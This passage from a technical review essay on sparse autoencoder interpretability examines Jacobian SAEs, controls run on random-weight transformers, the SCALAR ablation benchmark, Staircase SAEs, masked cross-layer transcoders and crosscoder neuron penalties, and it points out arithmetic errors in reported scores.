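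They also derived a formula for these entries by hand. The MLP computes $\mathbf{z} = W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1$, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each neuron, and multiplies the result by $W_2$. By the chain rule,

$$J^{\text{active}} = W_y^{\text{enc}}\, W_2\; \text{diag}\big(\phi'(\mathbf{z})\big)\; W_1\, W_x^{\text{dec}}$$

where $W_x^{\text{dec}}$ contains only the decoder directions of the active input latents, and $W_y^{\text{enc}}$ only the encoder rows of the active output latents. Each entry is a sum over the MLP's neurons. A neuron contributes the product of three numbers: how strongly the input latent drives it, how steeply it responds at that moment, and how strongly the output latent reads it.

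The derivative of an output latent with respect to an input latent can be zero even when many neurons link the two, because the neurons' contributions can cancel. It can also be zero on one input and nonzero on another. Suppose an input latent drives neuron A with weight 2 and neuron B with weight 1, and an output latent reads A with weight 0.5 and B with weight −1. If both neurons respond with slope 1, the derivative is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. If another feature switches B off, B's slope falls to 0 and the derivative rises to 1.

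The formula makes the penalty quick to compute. On Pythia-70m, training a Jacobian SAE pair on 100 million tokens took 72 minutes on one consumer graphics card, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take 66 minutes, so the penalty adds about 9% to the training time.

### What the penalty costs

Farnik and colleagues used the 70-, 160- and 410-million-parameter models from Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained each pair of SAEs on 300 million tokens. For Pythia-410m, each dictionary had 64 latents per dimension, or 65,536 in total. They then computed Jacobians on 10 million tokens of web text, which gave 10.24 billion derivatives.

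In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the penalised pair of SAEs had far fewer derivatives above the chosen thresholds than an ordinary pair. Small values of $\lambda$ had little effect and large ones damaged the reconstruction, but Farnik and colleagues found an intermediate range in which the Jacobian was much sparser and the language model's predictions were only slightly worse when the reconstructions replaced the real activations. The best value was about 0.5 for Pythia-410m and about 1 for Pythia-70m. The SAEs generally did worse in the middle layers than in early and late ones, and the researchers suspect that each layer needs its own settings.

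Nearly all the damage from a large $\lambda$ was to the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues don't explain this, but the likely reason is that training can lower the penalty by shrinking the output SAE's encoder, which appears in the formula for the derivatives. Shrinking it lowers every derivative at once, but also makes the output latents too weak to rebuild the MLP's output. The input SAE's decoder is also in the formula, but it can't shrink in the same way because Farnik and colleagues rescale each decoder direction to length 1 after every training step.

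Farnik and colleagues tested whether the penalty made the Jacobian sparser or only shrank its entries uniformly. They treated the Jacobian as one long list and compared its norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value, and the higher norms in between give more weight to large entries. Uniform shrinking would reduce all the norms in the same proportion, while greater sparsity would reduce L1 and L2 but leave L4 to L∞ roughly unchanged. In layer 4 of Pythia-70m, the penalty made the Jacobian slightly smaller, but most of the change was greater sparsity.

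The latents of Jacobian SAEs were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs. Farnik and colleagues measured this with fuzzing, a test that uses two language models. The first writes an explanation of a latent from texts that activate it. The second sees texts with some tokens highlighted and judges from the explanation whether those tokens activate the latent. The two kinds of SAE got very similar scores in all layers of Pythia-70m and in the layers tested of Pythia-410m.

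### What the strongest connections look like

The group also examined some of the latent pairs with the largest average derivatives in layer 15 of Pythia-410m. In one pair, both latents respond to the token just before "'t" in words like "didn't" and "couldn't". Both latents in other pairs respond to "non-", to fragments of German names, or to text about food service. In these pairs, the MLP's input and output latents seem to represent the same concept. Such links are easy to understand but are poor examples of one feature being computed from several others. Farnik and colleagues say that interpreting the pairs properly is a subtle problem and leave it to later work.

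A fifth pair shows why a derivative is an incomplete measure of influence. The output latent responds to "there" and to "may" or "would" after it. The input latent responds strongly to those verbs but only weakly to "there". In a text with "there may be", the derivative peaks at 0.33 and the input latent at 7.6, so the connection supplies about 2.5 of the output latent's activation of 4.6. In a text with "there was nothing", the derivative is again 0.33 but the input latent reaches only 0.57, so the connection supplies at most 0.2 of an output of 4.7. Both texts still count as having the same strong connection. The attribution scores in the LIB experiments avoid this problem because they multiply the derivative by the feature's activation.

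Derivatives predicted the effects of larger changes well in 97.7% of pairs. In a further sample of 10,000 pairs, Farnik and colleagues held all other latents fixed and found that the output latent was a linear function of the input latent in 88% of cases. In another 10% it was zero up to some point and linear beyond it, and the remaining 2% fitted neither pattern. Most of the failed predictions came from output latents that were close to switching off. Lowering the input by 1 turned them off, which the derivative could not predict. Jacobian SAEs gave a higher share of linear pairs than ordinary SAEs, so the penalty selects features for which the MLP acts more simply.

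### The same analysis on random weights

A penalty on connections will make them sparser in almost any network, so the results so far are weak evidence about what training does. Farnik and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on transformers with re-initialised weights. If the sparsity comes from learned computation, connections should be sparser in a trained model than in a random model with the same architecture.

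The trained model's Jacobian was sparser than the random model's in both of the layers reported, layer 15 of Pythia-410m and layer 3 of Pythia-70m. The paper plots the share of the 1,024 possible entries that exceed each of several thresholds, and describes the result in words rather than percentages. With ordinary SAEs, the trained model's Jacobian was somewhat sparser. Adding the penalty widened the gap, because it increased sparsity much more in the trained model than in the random one.

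The modest difference between trained and randomised models with ordinary SAEs is in one way the cleaner result, because the training of these SAEs doesn't reward sparse connections. Any sparsity is a by-product of finding features that describe the MLP's inputs and outputs well. Farnik and colleagues conclude that such features align with the MLP's computation slightly better than chance, and that aligning them further requires the penalty. The larger difference under the penalty suggests that the trained MLP has bases with sparse connections that SAEs can find, and that a random MLP has fewer of them or none.

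In their lay summary for the conference, Farnik and colleagues write that the wiring of the random copies "stayed dense". The paper makes the weaker claim that the penalty helped much less in random models, which is compatible with some gain there too.

### Interpretability scores on random transformers

The idea for this control came from a study of ordinary SAEs on which Farnik, Tim Lawson and Laurence Aitchison also worked. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the usual measures of SAE quality can tell a trained transformer from a random one. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with four altered versions:

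- one with every weight matrix, including the token embeddings, replaced by Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
- one with the same noise everywhere except in the matrices that convert tokens to activations and activations to predictions
- the model as it was at initialisation, before any training
- the trained model with fresh random noise as the embedding of each token, so that the same word looks different every time it occurs

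The noisy-embedding version served as a check that the score could fail at all. For each SAE, the group scored 100 latents by fuzzing.

In Pythia-6.9b, the interpretability scores for the trained and random models overlapped across layers, while those for noisy embeddings were close to chance. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations were often similar too. A high interpretability score therefore does not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

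Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over distinct tokens. In random models, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while in trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. A latent that responds to a single token is easy to explain, which is probably much of the reason random models scored highly.

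Heap and colleagues suggest that random weights yield sparse features because language is already sparse, with most words and topics absent from most sentences, and a random network can preserve this structure. Suppose the activations are $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a long list of features with few active at once and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$, which contains the same features in new directions. In toy experiments, the outputs of random MLPs even looked sparser than their inputs.

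Given these results, the Jacobian looks like a better test of what a model has learned than interpretability scores, and Farnik and colleagues present it that way. However, their models are at the small end of the range. Heap and colleagues found that random versions of small models such as Pythia-70m got relatively low interpretability scores, and that the gap between random and trained models narrowed as models got larger. Since interpretability scores already show some difference at 70 million parameters, the Jacobian's advantage would be more convincing if it were shown at 6.9 billion.

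Other comparisons have also found differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which interpretability scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers, and another study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They argue that chess differs from language because an important concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data. A random network may therefore pass on features already present in its input in one domain but not in another.

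### Sparser, or only smaller?

Farnik and colleagues compared trained and random models by counting derivatives above absolute thresholds. This count cannot distinguish a sparser Jacobian from a uniformly smaller one, as the row of 1,000 connections showed.

A reader commenting on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* objected that the count would show a gain in sparsity even if training only multiplied an MLP's output by a small constant. Farnik agreed that more data on trained and random models would help, but said this comparison was not a central claim of the paper. The group knew of the general problem, and their check with norms deals with it when comparing Jacobian SAEs with ordinary ones, but they report no such check for the comparison between trained and random models.

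Uniform shrinking lowers the share of Jacobian entries above every threshold, whereas a Jacobian that becomes sparser while its total size stays the same has fewer entries above low thresholds but more above very high ones. Counting at several thresholds can therefore distinguish these cases only if the counts move in opposite directions. Farnik and colleagues report that the trained model has fewer entries above the thresholds, which would be expected under either explanation.

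The wider gap under the penalty is not conclusive, because the penalty's effect also depends on the size of the MLP's output. If the outputs are half as large, the derivatives also halve, but the squared reconstruction error falls to a quarter, so the same $\lambda$ has twice the weight relative to that error. The penalty would therefore push a trained MLP harder towards sparsity if its outputs were smaller than those of its random counterpart, unless the activations of both networks were first rescaled to a common size. The paper does not describe such a step. Comparing the two networks at equal relative reconstruction error would remove this difference, but the paper gives trade-off curves only for trained models.

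The commenter suggested a measure that doesn't depend on scale, such as the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. Squaring this ratio and dividing by the number of entries makes it easier to interpret. The result is the share of entries that would give the same ratio if those entries were equally strong and the rest were zero. It is 100% when all the entries are equal and about 64% when they follow a normal distribution.

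Farnik and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation, over pairs of latents, of each pair's average absolute derivative, which allows a rough calculation of this share for the trained models. The share comes to 45% for layer 3 of Pythia-70m, 44% for layer 7 of Pythia-160m and 23% for layer 15 of Pythia-410m. The connections found by Jacobian SAEs are therefore more concentrated than normally distributed values would be, most clearly in the largest model, but they are spread over far more than a few pairs. The calculation counts every pair once, although some pairs are active together thousands of times and the typical pair only two to six times, so the figures for an average token could be quite different. Without the same statistics for random models, we cannot tell what training contributed.

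In the same statistics, the median pair has an average absolute derivative of 0.0087 in the Pythia-70m layer and 0.00068 in the Pythia-410m layer, about 13 times less. A threshold of 0.01 is therefore just above the median in the smaller model and about 15 times the median in the larger one. Greater sparsity in Pythia-410m may explain some of the difference, but the number of entries above 0.01 is not a comparable measure of sparsity in the two models.

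Scale-free measures also have weaknesses. Farnik considered dividing each Jacobian by its L2 norm but thought that norm depends too much on the many middling entries, and preferred L4 or L∞, which depend mostly on the largest. With those norms, a single outlier could make every other entry look negligible. The commenter also pointed out that stretching a layer's activations along one direction and retraining the SAEs makes the latent for that direction more active and increases its derivatives, while those of other latents hardly change. This alters the relative sizes of the connections, and so any measure based on them, even though the model could undo the stretch in its next layer and compute the same thing. Removing edges and running the rest of the network avoids this problem, because the result depends on the network's behaviour and not on the units of each latent.

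### A stricter random network

Whether the trained MLP has smaller derivatives than the random one depends partly on how the random weights were drawn, which Farnik and colleagues do not report. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the actual initial weights did, especially for the total activation of the latents in larger models. They think this is because training can greatly change the size of the weights.

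Random weights with the same variance as the trained weights can still produce derivatives of a different size. For example, a trained layer might multiply one direction by 3 and another by 1, so that the squares of its weights sum to 10. A random two-by-two matrix with the same expected sum multiplies every direction by about 2.2 (the square root of 5) on average. The trained layer's derivatives are then less than half the size of the random layer's if the model's activations lie mostly along the second direction, and larger if they lie along the first. Training shapes both the weights and the activations that reach them, so a mismatch is likely, but it is hard to guess which layer will have the larger derivatives.

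Randomising the whole transformer also changes the MLP's inputs. At layer 15 of a random model, features mostly represent single tokens, whereas a trained model has more abstract ones. A difference between the Jacobians could therefore come from these inputs rather than from anything the MLP has learned.

One could control for this by shuffling only the MLP's neurons in the trained model, so that each neuron keeps its input weights but takes another neuron's output weights. The MLP would receive the same inputs, its neurons would fire as before, and both weight matrices would keep their entries and singular values. Only the learned pairing of input and output weights would be lost. If SAEs retrained on the shuffled MLP gave a less sparse Jacobian by a scale-free measure, that would be good evidence that the sparsity comes from the MLP's learned computation. Because the inputs would be unchanged,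 both versions could also use the same input dictionary.

A random network may also have sparser Jacobians than one would expect. In Heap and colleagues' argument, a purely linear layer with random weights $W$ turns $D\mathbf{z}$ into $(WD)\mathbf{z}$. An ideal output dictionary would use the columns of $WD$, so each output latent would depend on exactly one input latent and the Jacobian would be perfectly sparse, even though the layer is untrained. Real MLPs are nonlinear and real dictionaries are imperfect, which is presumably why the random models had denser Jacobians than this.

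A trained MLP could have a sparser Jacobian than a random one because it computes each new feature from a few old ones, or because it is closer to linear and passes more features straight through. In the strongest pairs in Pythia-410m, the input and output features represent the same concept, which fits the second explanation better. Measuring how linear the random MLPs are would help to separate the two explanations. It would also help to count the output latents that depend on two or more inputs, since those are where the MLP combines features.

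Later work has randomised the dictionary instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which some parts are frozen at random values. The frozen versions did nearly as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept (0.69 against 0.72). They did as well at editing the model's behaviour through the latents (0.73 against 0.72). In a synthetic test with known features, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

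Any graph of connections between SAE latents depends on the assumption that the latents are the model's own features, and these results weaken that assumption. They also suggest another baseline, the Jacobian between two dictionaries with frozen random directions. If it were nearly as sparse as the Jacobian between two ordinary SAEs, the sparsity would depend little on the features that SAEs learn. The Jacobian may well do better on this test than the other measures, since it depends on how the features on the two sides of the MLP fit together, but the experiment has not yet been done.

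### How far the result reaches

The method covers one MLP at a time. It omits attention and does not test whether the features that give sparse connections through one layer also do so through the next. As the example of singular vectors showed, one can choose a basis that makes the connections in a single step sparse, so a sparse graph through one MLP is weaker evidence than a sparse graph through several layers with shared features would be.

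The models are small and of an older type. Farnik and colleagues derived their formula for MLPs like those in GPT-2, whereas most recent language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of neuron activations together. They expect the formula to be easy to extend to gated MLPs, and it probably is. But a commenter on the announcement mentioned evidence that transcoders work less well on gated models, and suspected that the greater flexibility of gated MLPs could also make sparse connections harder to find with Jacobian SAEs.

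Finally, the headline measure is the share of strong connections among the 32 latents active on each side at a given token, averaged over tokens. It does not show whether an output latent depends on the same few input latents throughout the dataset or on different ones in each context. For a typical pair of latents, the derivative varies from token to token by only about 25 to 40% of its average size. This suggests that connections are fairly stable when both latents are active, although most pairs were active together only a few times in the sample. The hypothesis also requires each output latent to have few strong partners in total. Farnik and colleagues do not report how many each one has, and they did not delete the weak connections to see whether the language model still works without them. Fillingham and colleagues later applied that test to Jacobian SAEs.

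## Cutting and penalising connections between dictionary features

Weak connections between features matter only if the language model behaves differently without them. Fillingham and colleagues tested this for pairs of sparse autoencoders by deleting connections and running the rest of the model. Two other projects trained dictionaries to have fewer connections. One learned which connections to switch off across a whole network, and the other penalised features that drive the same neuron. All three produced sparser descriptions of some kind, but it is hard to tell whether the sparsity is a property of the model or only of the dictionary.

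### The area under an ablation curve

SCALAR, a benchmark by Fillingham and colleagues, takes one dictionary before a part of the network and one after it. It ranks the edges between their latents by the integrated-gradients score used in the LIB experiments and keeps only the strongest $n$, so each later latent receives input only from the earlier latents still connected to it.

The benchmark then compares the cut model's predictions with the original's by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

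$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $t$ and $q(t)$ is the cut model's. The divergence is zero when the two agree. Plotting it against the number of edges kept gives an ablation curve, and the area under this curve is the absolute score. Lower is better. Dividing by the number of possible edges gives the relative score.

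Most of the experiments used a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. Two ordinary dictionaries of 512 latents each have 262,144 possible edges between them, so a pair whose divergence stayed at 0.5 at every number of edges would score about 131,000.

The horizontal axis is linear in the number of edges, so half of its width lies above 131,072 edges and the first 1,000 take up only 0.4%. A circuit small enough for a person to read therefore has almost no influence on the score. The dictionaries' reconstruction errors also affect the score, because the comparison is with the original model and the errors remain even when every edge is present.

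### Jacobian SAEs under the cutting test

Jacobian SAEs penalise the derivatives between latents on either side of an MLP, which should help them here. They did better than ordinary SAEs in the two middle layers but worse in the first and last.

| MLP layer | Ordinary SAEs | Jacobian SAEs | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 977 | 6,860 | +602% |
| Second | 55,500 | 41,900 | −24.5% |
| Third | 157,000 | 142,000 | −9.6% |
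| Fourth | 135,000 | 154,000 | +14.1% |

The very large percentage in the first layer matters little because both scores there are small. The comparison also favours Jacobian SAEs because Fillingham and colleagues tried twelve penalty strengths in each layer and kept the one with the best score.

The reported overall improvement of 8.54% results from an arithmetic error. The table gives the first two layers in units of 10,000 and the last two in units of 100,000, and the entries were added without converting them. In common units, the totals are about 348,000 and 345,000, an improvement of 1.1%. This is well within the uncertainty of the scores, so the Jacobian penalty made no clear overall difference on this test.

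An appendix helps to explain why. In it, Fillingham and colleagues compare each cut model with the uncut version that already contains the dictionaries' errors, which comes closer to measuring sparsity alone. In the third layer, the strongest penalty lowered the score on this comparison from 102,700 to 9,500, while the ordinary score rose from 157,000 to 403,000. The penalty had produced a pair of dictionaries whose connections were easy to cut but which copied the model badly.

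The fourth layer lacked even this trade-off, since every penalty strength made the sparsity-only score worse. Fillingham and colleagues suggest that they may have missed the best strength, or that the first and last layers are harder to make sparse in this way.

### Staircase SAEs and the relative score

The Jacobian penalty is also hard to extend beyond MLPs. Fillingham and colleagues estimate that storing the full Jacobian of one attention sublayer in GPT-2 Small would take about 2.25 terabytes. Their alternative, the Staircase SAE, lets later layers reuse latents from earlier layers and does not penalise connections.

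Much of the information in the residual stream passes through a layer unchanged, but separately trained SAEs may still represent it differently before and after. If each SAE splits plural nouns into ten latents, but along different lines, up to 100 edges can appear between them even though the model is only copying information. In a Staircase SAE, all layers share one list of latents. The first dictionary uses the first 512, the next uses the first 1,024, and so on. Each layer has its own biases, which can switch off inherited latents that aren't useful there. At a given layer, 55 to 75% of the active latents came from earlier parts of the list.

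This reuse depended on letting later layers adjust the shared latents. When Fillingham and colleagues prevented that, later layers rarely used the inherited latents, and the dictionaries performed worse than ordinary SAEs. So the latents that best suited the first layer were of little use in later layers, and the sharing came from fitting one set of latents to several layers at once.

Across the MLP blocks, which include the residual stream, the reported gain over ordinary SAEs is 59.67% on the relative score and 19.24% on the absolute score. Both figures contain the same error, and adding the scores in common units changes them to about 52% and 3%. For whole transformer blocks, the same correction raises the relative gain from the reported 63.15% to 72%, but the absolute score worsens by 64% rather than the reported 29.46%.

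The two scores disagree because Staircase pairs have more possible edges. Unused latents add to that number without changing anything the network does. A Staircase SAE that switched off every inherited latent would have the same circuits and the same absolute score as an ordinary SAE. But its relative score would improve by 50% in the first transformer block, where the pair has twice as many possible edges, and by 95% in the fourth, where it has 20 times as many.

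| Transformer block | Possible edges, compared with ordinary SAEs | Change in absolute score | Change in relative score | Relative change from unused latents alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2× | −7% | −53% | −50% |
| Second | 6× | +64% | −73% | −83% |
| Third | 12× | +107% | −83% | −92% |
| Fourth | 20× | +126% | −89% | −95% |

In every block but the first, Staircase SAEs improved the relative score by less than adding unused latents would have. The same is true of the MLP blocks, where the score improved by 78% in the first block and by 45 to 49% in the other three. Doubling the number of possible edges in these blocks would by itself improve the score by 50%. The ablation curves stop at 262,144 edges for every pair, so the absolute scores compare the two designs at equal numbers of edges. By that measure, Staircase SAEs are clearly better only in the first MLP block, where their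 score is 55% lower.

Fillingham and colleagues tested three MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small on three prompts and found a relative gain of 38.7%, but the absolute scores were worse in all three blocks, by 6%, 9% and 56%. These scores cover only the strongest million edges, out of about 604 million for the ordinary SAEs. The divergence averages between 6 and 10 nats over that range, while guessing uniformly among all of GPT-2's tokens would give roughly 7 or 8. The cut models were therefore barely working, so their scores are weak evidence of how many edges GPT-2 needs to keep its behaviour.

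Raters found the latents of the two designs equally easy to interpret. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 latents of each type from GPT-2 Small, they preferred the ordinary ones 348 times and the Staircase ones 342 times, and had no preference in the other 310.

### A mask over every connection

SCALAR examines one step of the network at a time. The post *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes an attempt to make a whole model sparse at once, so that each latent has the same few incoming connections on every input. This aim is close to the full hypothesis and stricter than that of Jacobian SAEs.

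The model was Pythia-70m, which has six layers. At each layer the author trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLP and an SAE to describe the output of attention, with 4,096 latents in each dictionary. A latent in an earlier dictionary $u$ writes a direction into the residual stream, and the encoder of a later dictionary $d$ reads from it. The overlap between the direction written and the direction read is called a virtual weight:

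$$V_{ud} = W^{\text{enc}}_d\, W^{\text{dec}}_u$$

With 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, most of these overlaps are small but not zero, and together they can have a large effect, as in the row of 1,000 connections.

To remove them, the author multiplied every virtual weight by an entry of a mask $M$ that is either 0 or 1. The later latents' activations $F_d$ are then

$$F_d = \sigma\Big(\sum_u (M_{ud}\odot V_{ud})\,F_u\Big)$$

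where $\sigma$ is the dictionary's activation function and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Training learned the mask together with the dictionaries. Each entry had an adjustable value between 0 and 1, which the model rounded when it ran, and a penalty on the mask pushed connections towards 0. As a rounded value has no useful slope, the gradients came from the unrounded one.

During training, the dictionaries ran in two modes. In the ordinary mode they received the model's real activations, and in the sparse mode each layer received only what the masked connections passed on from earlier latents. The training loss included the reconstruction errors in both modes, the difference between the modes and the penalty on the mask. The author included the difference term because a network trained only in the sparse mode could learn to reproduce Pythia's activations by a method other than Pythia's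 own.

The mask did not cover two parts of the computation. The sparse network used the original model's attention patterns and layer-norm scales, so it does not explain why attention moves information from one token to another. Every latent also received unrestricted direct input from the activations at the start of the network. A latent with 100 connections in this experiment therefore has 100 connections to other latents plus a dense connection to the embedding of the current token. That extra input might determine much of the activation of a latent that responds mostly to particular words.

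Varying the penalty produced networks with different numbers of connections, measured as the median over latents that were ever active. Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections grew, but it remained high. Even with every connection switched on, the sparse mode did worse than standard dictionaries because its errors compound. The first layer's dictionaries introduce small errors, and each later layer's dictionaries work from inputs that already contain the errors of the layers before.

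Many latents also died, meaning that they stopped activating on any input. If fewer than 512 of the 4,096 latents (12.5%) survive, a dictionary has fewer working latents than the layer has dimensions. About as many died in standard dictionaries trained for comparison, so the training set-up was probably at fault. Even more latents were inactive in the sparse mode, which suggests that the mask may have added a separate problem.

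In the run with about 100 connections per latent, the author looked at the first few live latents in several dictionaries and at their strongest inputs. Some connections made sense. For example, a latent for the education sections of biographies ultimately drew on latents for words like "university" and "faculty". Others did not, such as a strong input to a latent active after the letter "y" from a latent active after words like "digital" and "visual".

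The author concluded that the results were too ambiguous to show whether the approach works. The author estimated that clear gains in interpretability would require fewer than about 20 connections per latent, but these networks sometimes had hundreds. The post also lacks an important baseline, which is to look at the largest virtual weights of standard dictionaries. The author doubted that the masked version gave much more insight than this but had no time to check.

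### One "animal" connection becomes hundreds

One latent in the run responded to capitalised words after "of". Most of its 169 connections seemed to come from latents for the word "of" in different contexts. The model probably needs only one piece of information here, whether the previous word was "of", but the dictionary had no single latent for it.

In feature splitting, a dictionary replaces one general latent with several more specific ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. A single yes-or-no fact about the position of a name was spread over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common, and the sets hardly overlapped.

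A related problem is absorption, in which a general latent is inactive on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific latent is active instead. The ordinary training objective favours this. Suppose a layer represents "animal" by a direction $\mathbf{w}_1$ and adds a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{w}_2$ for "elephant". A natural dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both are active when the text mentions an elephant. A sparser dictionary has one latent for $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$ that is active for elephants, and another for $\mathbf{w}_1$ that is active for all other animals. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparser one never needs more than one active latent.

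Suppose a later feature depends only on whether the text mentions an animal. It needs one connection in the natural dictionary. In the dictionary with sparser activations it needs two, or 1,001 if 1,000 animals have their own latents. Making the activations sparser has therefore made the connections denser, even though the model is the same.

Absorption appears to be common. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average rates of up to about 35% across a range of dictionaries, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. *A is for Absorption* (2024) notes that absorption could make the number of latents needed to describe a model's behaviour much larger than expected. A better choice of features would therefore probably merge some of the dense connections between SAE latents.

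In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, the penalty on the mask did not prevent the 169 connections to the "of" latent. A reader of the post hoped that penalising connections would discourage splitting, because split features complicate the graph. This is a reasonable argument, since a single "animal" latent would mean 1,000 fewer edges. The author proposed using Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce splitting, or grouping split latents by hand into a single node, as Anthropic does in its circuits.

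This kind of dictionary may not allow a complete solution. Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that a model can use both the general and the specific direction. One later feature might respond to all animals, while another responds to the whole elephant direction $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$. A dictionary with a latent for each would be useful for tracing connections, but if both were fully active for an elephant, their sum would be $2\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$, which includes the animal direction twice and so reconstructs the activations incorrectly.

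### Features that share a neuron

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies how often several latents in a crosscoder drive the same MLP neuron, and its penalty is not on edges. A crosscoder is a dictionary whose latents each have one activation but a separate direction in each of several layers. If only one latent drives a neuron, researchers can work out the neuron's response from that latent alone.

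The contribution of latent $j$ to the input of neuron $k$ is

$$c_{jk} = \big|\,u_j\,(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{d}_j)_k\,\big|$$

where $u_j$ is the latent's activation, $\mathbf{d}_j$ its direction before the MLP and $W_{\text{in}}$ the MLP's first weight matrix. The latent with the largest contribution is the dominant one, and its share is its contribution divided by the sum of all of them. The penalty is the average contribution of all the other latents.

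The main experiments used a four-layer model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 latents, of which about 20 are active on a typical token. If 20 latents contributed equally, each would have a 5% share, but in an ordinary crosscoder the dominant latent already had 30%. The penalty raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% when the error rose by 25%. Pythia language models with 14 million to a billion parameters showed similar trade-offs.

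The researchers then deleted all but the dominant contribution at each neuron and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In the second layer, a moderately penalised crosscoder kept 63% of the performance it recovered with all its latents, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The latents were about as interpretable with the penalty as without it. Using short explanations of the latents, a language model correctly recognised 88% of the texts that activated a latent and 92% of those that did not, compared with 90% and 91% without the penalty.

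Reconstruction error understates how much performance is lost with stronger penalties. A penalty that raised the error by only about 20% halved the share of the second layer's performance that the crosscoder recovered, compared with no penalty, even with all its latents in use. Crosscoders also did much worse in later layers. With all latents in use, they recovered over 90% of the MLP's contribution to performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last, with or without the penalty. A description with one latent per neuron can therefore explain only a small part of what the last layer's MLP does.

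A high dominant share does not mean that features in one layer depend on few features in the previous one. Suppose four features each drive a separate neuron, and a later feature adds up all four neurons. Every neuron has a dominant share of 100%, but the later feature depends on all four earlier ones. A later feature can also depend on few earlier ones when the dominant share is low. If one neuron computes $a + b$ and another $a - b$, and both are in their linear range, each has a dominant share of about 50% when $a$ and $b$ are similar in size. A later feature that adds the two neurons gets $2a$ and depends on $a$ alone. The dominant latent also varies by neuron and by token, so a high share doesn't require a fixed set of connections.

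Features that share a neuron may combine nonlinearly. For example, if features $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, a neuron could detect "$a$ and $b$" by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is positive only when both are present. An MLP in which every neuron had just one input feature could transform each feature separately but could not combine them in this way. A strong penalty therefore removes from the description the interactions required for such computations, which may partly explain why performance falls.

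### Found or imposed

A dictionary can satisfy a penalty on connections by leaving out information, whether or not the model's own connections are sparse. The Jacobian SAEs in the third layer of the Shakespeare model did this under the strongest penalty, as shown by the damage to the model's predictions.

A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's outputs by a different method from the layer's own, which is harder to notice. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. A transcoder normally learns this correctly, with two latents per input, one for positive and one for negative values. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that activated on this input and produced the whole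 output by itself. Using one latent instead of three made the transcoder's activations sparser, but the original layer has no such mechanism.

The real layer's Jacobian is diagonal because each output depends only on its own input, whereas the transcoder's extra latent makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. Olah found that penalising the difference between the two Jacobians largely removed the false latent. He would not expect a perfect match in real models, because superposition adds small derivatives that a good description should leave out.

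Cross-layer transcoders have more ways to make such substitutions because their latents can write to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that they can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The mask on Pythia-70m could therefore keep a small set of connections that the original model does not use. The author's extra loss term reduces this risk by keeping the sparse mode close to the ordinary one, but the ordinary mode is itself a transcoder and may also compute differently from the original model.

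The crosscoder experiment also tested the penalty on modular addition, the task from the LIB experiments. Each neuron in such a network combines at least a sine and a cosine, so an accurate description should not assign it to one feature. The penalty failed on this network, where reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant share passed 60%. In the story-writing model, the share could reach 92% with a moderate increase in error. This is evidence that the penalty cannot impose one feature per neuron on every network. It is weaker evidence that the story-writing model itself has one feature per neuron, given how much performance the strongly penalised crosscoders lost.

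None of these experiments applied its penalty to a network with randomised weights. The neuron-shuffling control suggested for Jacobian SAEs would also work here, as long as the real and shuffled networks were compared at the same loss of performance. If both had equally sparse connections, that would mean the sparsity came from the method. Even if the real network had sparser connections, individual connections could still be wrong.

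Checking the connections themselves requires intervening in the original model. For two latents that the mask has disconnected, one could add the earlier latent's direction to the model's real activations and see whether the later latent responds. If it does, the mask has omitted a real dependence. Inputs unlike the training data would make the test stricter, since two mechanisms that agree on the training data may differ on other inputs. When a feature is split across several latents, one would have to change them all together, because each might seem unimportant by itself.

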